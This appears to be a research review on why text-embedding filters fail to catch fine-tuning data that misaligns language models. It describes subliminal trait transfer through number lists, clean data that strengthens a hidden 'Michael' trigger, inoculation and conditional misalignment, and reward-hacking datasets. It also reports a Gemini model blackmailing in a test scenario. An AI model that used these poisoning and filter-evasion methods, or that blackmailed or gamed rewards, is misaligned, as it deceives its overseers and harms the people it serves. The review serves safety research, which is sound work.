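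| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The effect depends on the model. News stories weakened refusals a lot in Qwen and Llama but hardly at all in Gemma. Gemma is the largest of the three, but it also belongs to a different family, so the table can't show that size protects a model. The fall for Shakespearean English in Qwen probably occurred because the original model already complied with many harmful requests in that style, which left less room for an increase.

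These results concern refusals only. A model may draft a harmful legal document because it has just learned to draft legal documents on request, without having acquired any malicious aim. Even without further fine-tuning, 32 of the 36 models that the researchers tested complied more often with harmful requests than with the same requests stripped of their style words. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that fine-tuning on data with harmless content can substantially weaken refusals.

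A legal document is easy to recognise from its embedding, but a harmless one would lie near other harmless legal documents. If a filter removed the fifth of a legal-document dataset closest to some harmful references, the remaining examples would still all be legal documents. A developer who wants a model that can write legal documents couldn't remove the style entirely. Xiao and colleagues instead mixed 50 safe responses to harmful requests, in the same style, into the 10,000 training examples. Compliance with harmful requests then stayed below the original model's level in all 18 combinations of model and style.

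### The same content as advice and as code

Bad advice misaligns models more than insecure code does, possibly because the advice datasets consist of people asking for recommendations, much like the questions used to test for misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets to isolate the effect of format.

| Dataset | Original | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | A user asks whether new exercise and supplements affect blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says that either disqualifies the user | A programming task with data fields such as `started_new_exercise_routine` and `weeks_since_started` |
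| Unpopular tastes | A user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos | A user asks for a function called `preferred_music_style()`, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence |
| Insecure code | The assistant completes a program and leaves a dot unescaped in the pattern that checks web addresses | A user asks for a simple way to check addresses, and the assistant recommends the flawed pattern and calls the fix unnecessary fussiness |

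Misalignment on the standard questions fell in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average, which is a large drop for a change that is supposed to leave the content unchanged. But the content still matters, since a little under half of the effect remained and, in the controls, correct advice in the same format doesn't misalign models.

The directions of change inside the models also suggest that format matters. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the first dataset contains dangerous advice and the second is about music. The direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from a rewritten version of the same dataset, and −0.12 with the direction from the code version of the tastes dataset.

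Li and colleagues conclude that the advice format misaligns models more than the code format, but they report that misalignment fell both when they rewrote advice as code and when they rewrote code as advice. If format were the only factor, rewriting insecure code as advice should have increased misalignment. Perhaps rewriting weakens a dataset's effect in either direction, for example by making the conversations less natural.

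The content also changes slightly. The assistant leaves the flaw without comment in the original insecure code, but in the advice version it defends the flaw and talks the user out of the fix, which is arguably worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of their advice datasets, compared with insecure code, to how they generated the advice rather than to anything inherent in code. But their datasets differ both in how they were generated and in whether they contain code, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. The model's earlier training also matters. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, note that insecure code misaligned Qwen-Coder-32B, a version of Qwen specialised for programming, but not the ordinary Qwen-32B.

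A lower score on the standard questions doesn't prove that the misalignment has gone. Those questions are conversational, and a model trained on code may misbehave mainly when a question looks like code. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they asked for answers as Python strings. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports more generally that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar structure, and when the prompt leaves more room for a coherent harmful answer. Most likely, bad content causes the misalignment and format affects which prompts reveal it.

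An encoder would have no trouble telling a chat from a Python function. The trouble is that this difference can swamp the one that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector has length 1 and consists of a content part of length 0.8 and a format part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. The reference is a piece of bad medical advice in chat format. Correct advice on the same question has the same format, and its content part has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the reference's. Its score is

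0.8² × 0.95 + 0.6² = 0.968.

The bad advice rewritten as code has the same content part as the reference. If its format part is perpendicular to the reference's, its score is only 0.8² = 0.64. The filter would then remove the correct advice long before the code version of the bad advice.

References in both formats would fix this particular ranking, since the harmful code would then have a close match, but harmless medical software would also score high. Format alone would never show that a text is dangerous, because most code and most requests for advice are harmless.

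### Response length

Length, an even simpler property than format, can distort these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. GPT-4o wrote the safe advice in response to the same questions. The model became misaligned in the first phase and recovered after only about 40 safe examples. More surprisingly, it stayed aligned in the third phase.

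The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which may explain why the cure looked easy and lasting. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. Length doesn't explain the whole phenomenon, because the first phase did produce emergent misalignment. But the result casts some doubt on other reports of quick recovery, unless the good and bad answers in those experiments were equally long.

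Tests of embeddings on such pairs need the same precaution, because a probe trained on the unmatched financial data could separate safe from risky answers by length alone. A probe that did this would tend to flag the safe answers in new data where the risky ones were longer.

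## Is the effect of an example fixed by its text?

In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, risky financial advice misaligned a model in the first phase of training but not in the third, after the model had trained on safe advice. A text embedding can't reflect this difference, because an encoder gives a text the same vector regardless of when the model trains on it.

Suppose a filter removes an example x if a score s(e(x)) exceeds some threshold, where e(x) is the embedding of x. If x damages a model in one set of circumstances and does no harm in another, its score is the same in both, so the filter makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one of them. A better encoder wouldn't help, and neither would an LLM judge that reads only the example.

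The argument appears valid, but its importance depends on how often, and by how much, circumstances change an example's effect. Researchers have tested this by varying the model, the rest of the training data and the prompts used to look for misbehaviour.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, provides the clearest evidence that the model matters. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a teacher to love owls, had it continue number sequences, and filtered out answers that referred to the trait. Students trained on the remaining numbers still chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Code and worked solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits.

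Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In most cases, the transfer did require the student and teacher to come from the same original model. A student built on a different model usually learned nothing about owls from the same numbers, although the numbers' embeddings are the same whichever student is trained on them.

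A single list of numbers also reveals very little about its source, because an owl-loving teacher and an ordinary one could both write it. They differ only in how often they write each list. Let t be the total variation distance between the two teachers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of lists. Then no score for single lists, however clever, can tell the two teachers' outputs apart with an AUC above

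1/2 + t − t²/2.

If t were 0.1, the limit would be 0.595. A student can still learn the trait because it trains on thousands of lists, and the small differences add up.

The student may even acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each possible answer. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher that preferred emerald could make a student favour green. A developer who knew the teacher's trait would still have to test for related ones.

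### The theorem and its assumptions

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it for a teacher and a student that both start with weights θ₀. Acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let z(θ) be a model's outputs on the training prompts, and let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If Δ is small,

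z(θ₀ + Δ) − z(θ₀) ≈ JΔ.

The student now takes one gradient step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, the step is δ = ηJᵀJΔ. Its dot product with the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points against the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs (JΔ ≠ 0). If the teacher learned to love owls through a gradient step that lowered its loss on remarks about owls, the student's step also lowers that loss, to a first approximation. The derivation holds even if the training prompts never mention owls.

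The proof assumes the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. With other weights, the student would have a different J, and the dot product could be negative. The proof also assumes a small change in the teacher and covers only the student's first step. In practice, students train for thousands of steps, usually on text sampled from the teacher rather than on its full output probabilities.

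Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the explanation holds over many training steps. They gave a small handwritten-digit classifier three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% by chance.

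The cosine similarity between the student's gradient and the gradient for digit recognition averaged 0.0075 but was positive in 78% of steps. Removing this overlap from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small overlap therefore accounted for nearly all of the transfer. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar explanation through a separate derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. In experiments with the same kind of task, they also found that transfer requires a shared initialization.

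Zhang and Chen's experiments suggest that the condition JΔ ≠ 0 matters in practice. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to match only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Two small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41%. A teacher can thus have a trait that barely shows in its outputs on a particular task, so it could produce risky data for one task and safe data for another.

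### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Number sequences are unusual training data. Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An LLM judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal. For comparison, they trained other students on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal.

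Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as their favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 points each for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had the same kind of teacher paraphrase sentences critical of its favourite animal, including one that calls dolphins "vicious bullies". Dolphins still gained 18.1 points and eagles 12.8, about as much as with unrelated sentences. A second judge found that the teacher had softened the criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

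An embedding-based filter would treat these two datasets differently, even though their effects were nearly equal. If its references were fond remarks about dolphins, it would probably remove many of the attacks on dolphins, because encoders capture topic better than stance, and it would keep the sentences about microscopes. It would also have trouble separating the two teachers' paraphrases of the same sentence, because developers train encoders to give paraphrases similar vectors.

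The finding about contradiction is a little weaker than it sounds. Students trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences did not come to like dolphins less. They named dolphins in 34.4% of their answers, compared with 31.8% before training, and the difference was not significant. Copying insults in this format evidently does little to change a model's preferences, so the hidden signal had little to counteract. Gisler and colleagues also concede that subtle differences in meaning may have survived their checks.

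The paraphrase study shows that a text's meaning doesn't determine its effect, which is a problem for encoders because their developers train them to represent meaning. The argument makes a different claim, that the same text can have different effects. The study can't show this because its two teachers wrote different texts, but the claim is supported by evidence that the effect depends on a shared starting point.

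### How meaningless data can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism that would explain both findings. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations in roughly one direction, much as adding a steering vector would. The shift makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, affects everything else it writes, including the numbers it generates.

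Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the side effects of loving cats in the numbers. A student can reproduce those side effects by learning the same shift as the teacher, and because the two share the same underlying model, that shift also makes the student love cats. In a different model, loving cats would have different side effects, so training on the numbers would not move it toward loving cats.

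Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the resulting data transmitted almost none of the trait, although the teacher still had its instruction. The trait did transfer when they dropped the instruction and added the direction instead. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. The account also predicts which traits transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, four of 16 animals had directions that could not make the model prefer them, and students didn't learn to prefer those four from numbers either.

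A test in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports the idea of accidental side effects. If a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, adding random noise to the model's weights should obscure that association and weaken the transfer. But when Hadley and Gultepe gave teacher and student the same noise, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. The signal therefore seems to depend on quirks of the particular model, which an outside encoder cannot represent.

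However, Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the steering vector. They found that students learned such a vector only when the teacher had been steered with one, not when it had only received an instruction. The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups measured this. Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a direction computed from requests to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the teacher's instruction causes.

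Studies also disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Blank and colleagues observed it only with low-rank training (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights, and with adaptive optimisers, which scale each weight's updates separately. If they are right, whether the same numbers transmit a trait depends on how the student is trained. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without either. It also reports transfer between models that differ in their initial weights, training corpus, size and architecture. Its experiments use base models, which have had no chat training, and some experiments give the student the teacher's full token probabilities, a much richer signal than sampled text. Starting from the same weights seems to make transfer much easier without being strictly necessary.

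### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

The rest of the training set can matter as much as the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good advice with bad, the harmless examples diluted the harmful ones. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthens the effect of the harmful examples.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, and a student trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. With these lists added, the student answered 72.0% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't. Extra training doesn't explain the change, because a student trained on the 5,000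 lists alone for the same number of steps still answered in English.

The same 5,000 texts thus had no visible effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. A developer who tested the texts by training a model on them alone would have concluded they were harmless.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so a student could associate the teacher's trait with either. It tends to choose the task, which makes up most of the prompt and so requires a smaller adjustment. The association then stays invisible in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In the model, the fraction of the trait that the student shows when a conversation mentions Michael is

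L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q says how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while adding any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

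The formula also suggests that if a filter removed 4,000 of the 5,000 poisoned lists and none of the clean ones, L would fall only from 0.76 to 0.40. In the experiments, about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough for Qwen3-8B to start learning the trait. The regression model is a simplification, and it can't explain why Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

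The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with outdated bird names from a 19th-century book, so no teacher model had written the responses. With 600 such names, all in reply to Michael, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael sounded like a 19th-century speaker. When they added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%, though they found their LLM judge was lenient.

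A filter that scores examples separately can't detect any of this, because the danger comes from a contrast between examples. Embeddings of the prompts might reveal a cluster of users called Michael, but that wouldn't look suspicious.

### Inoculation prompts and conditional misalignment

The effect of a response depends on its prompt, and developers sometimes make use of this. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe inoculation prompting, in which a developer rewrites the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. If some responses cheat on programming tests, for example, the prompt can tell the model to hard-code the solution. Those responses then follow instructions, so training on them puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the skills the developers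 wanted.

Inoculated data pose the same problem for an embedding-based filter as the teaching-purpose control for insecure code. A filter that embeds only the responses can't distinguish inoculated examples from ordinary ones, and one that also embeds the prompts could rate the inoculated examples as more harmful.

Inoculation often hides misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues use "conditional misalignment" to describe a model that behaves well on standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. To inoculate GPT-4.1, they trained it on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same instructions did not misalign the original model or models trained on secure code.

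A second experiment used the 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same formatting instruction as the 90 facts. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without that instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it. Some models also gave his name when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

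These results make an example's effect hard to define, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the prompt. Whether researchers label a dataset "misaligning" or "harmless" therefore depends partly on their test questions, and a filter tuned on those labels will miss problems that those questions don't reveal.

The effect also depends on how natural a response is for the model that trains on it. Dubiński and colleagues made a dataset of obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asks for them. Under the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B, but only 11.6% after training on its own. In two other models, conditional misalignment increased as the training responses became less probable under the model before training. That probability is easy to compute with the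 model's weights, but a text embedding doesn't contain it. However, training on its own responses did not substantially protect Qwen3-32B.

Clarke and colleagues combined inoculation with clean data. Their poisoned examples were reward hacks whose prompt says that the only goal is to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were reward hacks, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when only 194 examples (20%) were reward hacks and the rest were clean.

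The increase appeared only with the inoculation prompt or, more weakly, with a similar one. With the ordinary instruction, the rate was 4.5%. The experiment used one small model with three runs per setting, and the researchers reported each run's worst checkpoint, so the rates are somewhat higher than a typical checkpoint's. The type of clean data also mattered. When general instructions replaced the matching tasks, the rate was 9.7%. When maths problems replaced them, it was 6.0%, which is no increase.

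### Replacing the writer instead of dropping the prompts

Commercial training data are much messier than the data in these experiments. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, from the same month, reports that filtering the fine-tuning data often works poorly for removing bad traits, although the first finding suggests it should work well.

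The researchers studied three traits of Gemini: it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it blackmails someone in a contrived test scenario, and it expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from another organisation, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' responses to them. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses. Both largely disappeared with the responses from Olmo's own training data, which other models had written. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model had written the responses.

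Next they looked for the responses that caused these behaviors. For date confusion, they singled out 734 prompts for which a response in one of the two sets mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for all others removed the confusion. Dropping the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

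The effect of removing a text depends on which other texts remain, which is a serious problem for filters however good the vectors are. An encoder could probably find most texts that mention dates. But a developer could remove every one of them and still have a model that doubts the date, because other Gemini responses apparently have the same effect. The researchers don't know whether those responses contain milder versions of the trait or imply a general Gemini character that includes it.

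Google DeepMind points out that replacing responses is a stronger intervention than deleting them, because the new responses teach different behaviour. A developer could also use embeddings for this, by finding the relevant prompts and having a better-behaved model rewrite the responses.

Google DeepMind treats its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. That inference is weaker now that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has reported transfer between models with different starting points. But the ordinary content of the responses could also explain the results, because the responses were not filtered as strictly as the data in the number experiments.

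### Can a score based on text still be useful?

The same text can harm one model and not another, because subliminal transfer is mostly limited to students that share the teacher's base model. This limit reduces the practical risk of relying on text-based filters. A developer who fine-tunes Llama on text written by people or by unrelated models may face little risk from subliminal transfer. The risk remains for developers who train a model on its own outputs or those of a closely related model, which is common.

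Subliminal effects can also be brittle. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), and many traits don't transfer. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal, and that paraphrasing can too. A developer could therefore try to remove any signal by having an unrelated model rewrite suspicious data. The choice of model matters because Gisler and colleagues' teacher models transmitted their preferences by paraphrasing.

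Provenance records may help developers find harmful examples that content checks can't detect. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for bad traits. If the model turns out to be misaligned, the developer can discard everything it wrote, including number lists that look ordinary. Storing and using these records takes almost no computation. However, they don't help with text of unknown origin, and they wouldn't have flagged the bird names, which came from a respectable book.

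A score can still be useful if it is wrong in some circumstances. The best prediction from text alone is the text's average effect over the circumstances in which developers are likely to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of bad medical advice misaligns a model in 95 of 100 realistic training runs, and good advice does so in 2. A filter that perfectly identified bad advice would seldom make the wrong decision. Number lists written by a model that loves owls have an average effect close to zero. A filter based on that average would keep them, which is right for most developers but wrong for one who trains the same model on them.

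A developer can also narrow the range of circumstances by choosing references that damaged the same base model under the same training settings. This choice adds information about the model that the vectors lack. It wouldn't solve the problem of clean data, because the developer would need references from a dataset with the same contrasts.

The argument is therefore close to decisive for subliminal data, but it has much less force for bad advice. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with no clean data, the model became misaligned on every kind of prompt they tested. When they added a trigger and general instruction data, it was misaligned only on prompts with the trigger. These additions changed where the harm appeared, but filtering out the advice would have been right in both cases.

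## Does distance in a model's representation space predict misalignment?

A text embedding is the same whichever model a developer fine-tunes, but activations come from that model and can reflect its quirks. Activations also provide the best evidence that closeness in a vector space is related to misalignment. Li and colleagues used them to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning on bad data.

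### Distance from the training prompts

Their procedure has five steps.

1. Collect test prompts. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. They had a small model answer each one under an instruction to be evil, and kept the 822 prompts that drew clearly harmful answers. This removes prompts that leave almost no room for harm.
2. Run the original model on every prompt in the misaligning dataset, record its activations at the last token of each prompt, and average them to get a centroid.
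3. Run the original model on each test prompt and compute the distance 1 − cos between its activations and the centroid.
4. Fine-tune the model on the misaligning dataset, have it answer the test prompts, and have an LLM judge (GPT-5.4) score each answer from 0 to 100 for harm.
5. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into bins of at most 20, and correlate distance with the average score in each bin.

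Li and colleagues compared each prompt's distance from the training prompts with how badly the model misbehaved on it. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations). The rank correlation averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, so models tended to misbehave more on prompts closer to their training prompts. Before fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07. The pattern therefore appears with fine-tuning, but researchers can compute the distances beforehand.

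### How strong the correlation is

Averaging within bins makes a correlation look much stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose the correlation across single prompts is r, the relationship is linear, and the rest of the variation is independent noise. Averaging n prompts at nearly the same distance leaves the trend intact but divides the variance of the noise by n. The correlation across bins is then about

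r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n).

With n = 20, a correlation of −0.22 across single prompts becomes −0.71 across bins, close to the average linear correlation of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report. By this rough calculation, distance explains only about 5% of the variation between single prompts. The trend can still be real, but distance would poorly predict how the model will answer any one question.

The researchers also report the result from each model's best layer, which exaggerates it somewhat because a model has dozens of layers to choose from. But they found negative correlations across many layers, so the pattern doesn't come from the choice of layer.

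The choice of distance can matter more. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the correlation becomes positive when straight-line distance replaces cosine distance. This model's activations point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities to the centroid between 0.95 and 0.99, but their lengths vary widely, so straight-line distance mostly measures length. Longer activations went with worse answers, and Li and colleagues don't know why.

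A more serious problem is that, in eight of the 12 settings, distance may partly be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. "Write me a poem" allows many answers, while a request to translate a sentence allows few. Open-ended prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer, and when GPT-5.4 rated the test prompts for open-endedness, the more open-ended ones tended to lie closer to the centroids of the three advice datasets. The low correlation before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers may rarely give them even to prompts that leave more room for them.

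Insecure code provides cleaner evidence because open-ended prompts were not much closer to its centroid. The four models trained on insecure code had correlations from −0.64 to −0.86 on the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

Li and colleagues' comparison with models that were only instructed to be evil is weaker evidence against the persona account than it first appears. The instructed models' correlations averaged −0.08, but they ranged from +0.69 for Gemma to −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was about the same, at −0.65. So in Olmo, the prompts near insecure code may be the ones that any model disposed to behave badly answers worst.

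### Prompts with the same meaning

Distance no longer predicts misalignment when the test prompts differ only in wording. Li and colleagues took the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment and appended one or a few random tokens in 200 different ways. The added tokens barely change the meaning, but scores for versions of the same question differed by an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. They used 100 paraphrases in a second test.

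| Fine-tuned model | Change to the prompt | Correlation with distance | Correlation with fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.75 |
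| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.33 |

If distance worked here, its correlations would be strongly negative. The last column uses a direction v that the researchers fitted to the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ) · v − yᵢ)² + α‖v‖²,

where xᵢ is the original model's activation vector for prompt i, μ is the training centroid, yᵢ is the fine-tuned model's harm score and α limits the size of v. Distance treats every direction away from the centroid alike, whereas this method learns which directions matter. The activations therefore contain information about the effect of wording that distance discards.

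But fitting v requires scores from a model that has already trained on the bad data. The fitted direction can help explain misalignment or choose further test questions, but a developer can't use it to check whether a dataset is dangerous before training on it.

### Predicting scores for single prompts

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also learned a predictor from activations, but tested it on single prompts instead of bins. They took the model's activations on each test prompt before narrow fine-tuning and computed the squared dot product with each of 150 random directions. A linear regression on these 150 numbers then predicted how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. On prompts held out from the regression, it explained 22% to 52% of the variation.

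Part of this success probably comes from detecting questions that invite harm. The predictions were about as good with activations from the pretrained model, which had received no safety training. The harmlessness of that model's own answers also correlated with the misaligned models' scores, typically at about 0.3. But different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment across the same questions, so the questions alone don't determine the scores.

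A second analysis helps explain why misalignment would spread to nearby prompts. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, and measured what share of each test prompt's activation lay along them. The larger the share, the more closely the change in that prompt's activation after fine-tuning matched the change in the training prompts' activations. In layer 32 of 64, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when they used random directions instead. In the last layer, it explained 26%.

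So training appears to change how a model responds to the training prompts and to other prompts it represents similarly. These experiments cover only three combinations of data and test questions, all with Qwen models.

### Shared tasks and shared topics

Two prompts can be similar because they share a topic or because they ask for the same kind of help. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated these two kinds of similarity by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12.

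Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring tended to misbehave when tutoring on other subjects. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The researchers found the same result in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of tasks and topics exactly.

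This is a problem for text encoders, which represent topic better than most other properties. If distance is measured from harmful medical advice, an encoder might place a request to summarise a medical article closer than a request for financial advice, even though misalignment would be more likely to spread to the financial request. The embedding would still partly reflect the task, because it also encodes words such as "summarise".

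Askin and colleagues had an LLM judge, without seeing any answers, rate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent harmful answer. Prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that open-endedness explains part of Li and colleagues' correlation.

They also studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each possible next token. This let them change the teacher while keeping the training text fixed. One comparison used the same prompts and the same responses, all written by a model misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the teacher was also misaligned on medical tutoring, but 12.8% of the time when the teacher was misaligned on sports summaries. Any distance computed from the text would be the same in both cases.

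The text still affected how much misalignment passed to the student. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 71.5% of the time after learning from misaligned teachers on varied everyday prompts, but about 30% after learning from them on maths problems, even with more examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes the work of Askin and colleagues as more artificial than its own experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't supply a teacher's full probabilities.

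### Two datasets with the same prompts

A filter has to identify dangerous data, whereas Li and colleagues' distance predicts where a model will misbehave after training on data already known to be bad. Their method can't separate a misaligning dataset from a control with the same prompts. The centroid is

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ h(pᵢ),

where h(pᵢ) is the activation vector at the last token of prompt pᵢ. This vector can't depend on the response, so bad medical advice and correct answers to the same questions have exactly the same centroid. Every test prompt is equally far from both datasets, though only the bad advice misaligns the model.

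Nearly all the controls that Domingues and colleagues used have this problem, because those controls share their prompts with the misaligning data. Zhang and colleagues made another pair of datasets from real chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The prompts can't explain that difference either, because both datasets use the same questions.

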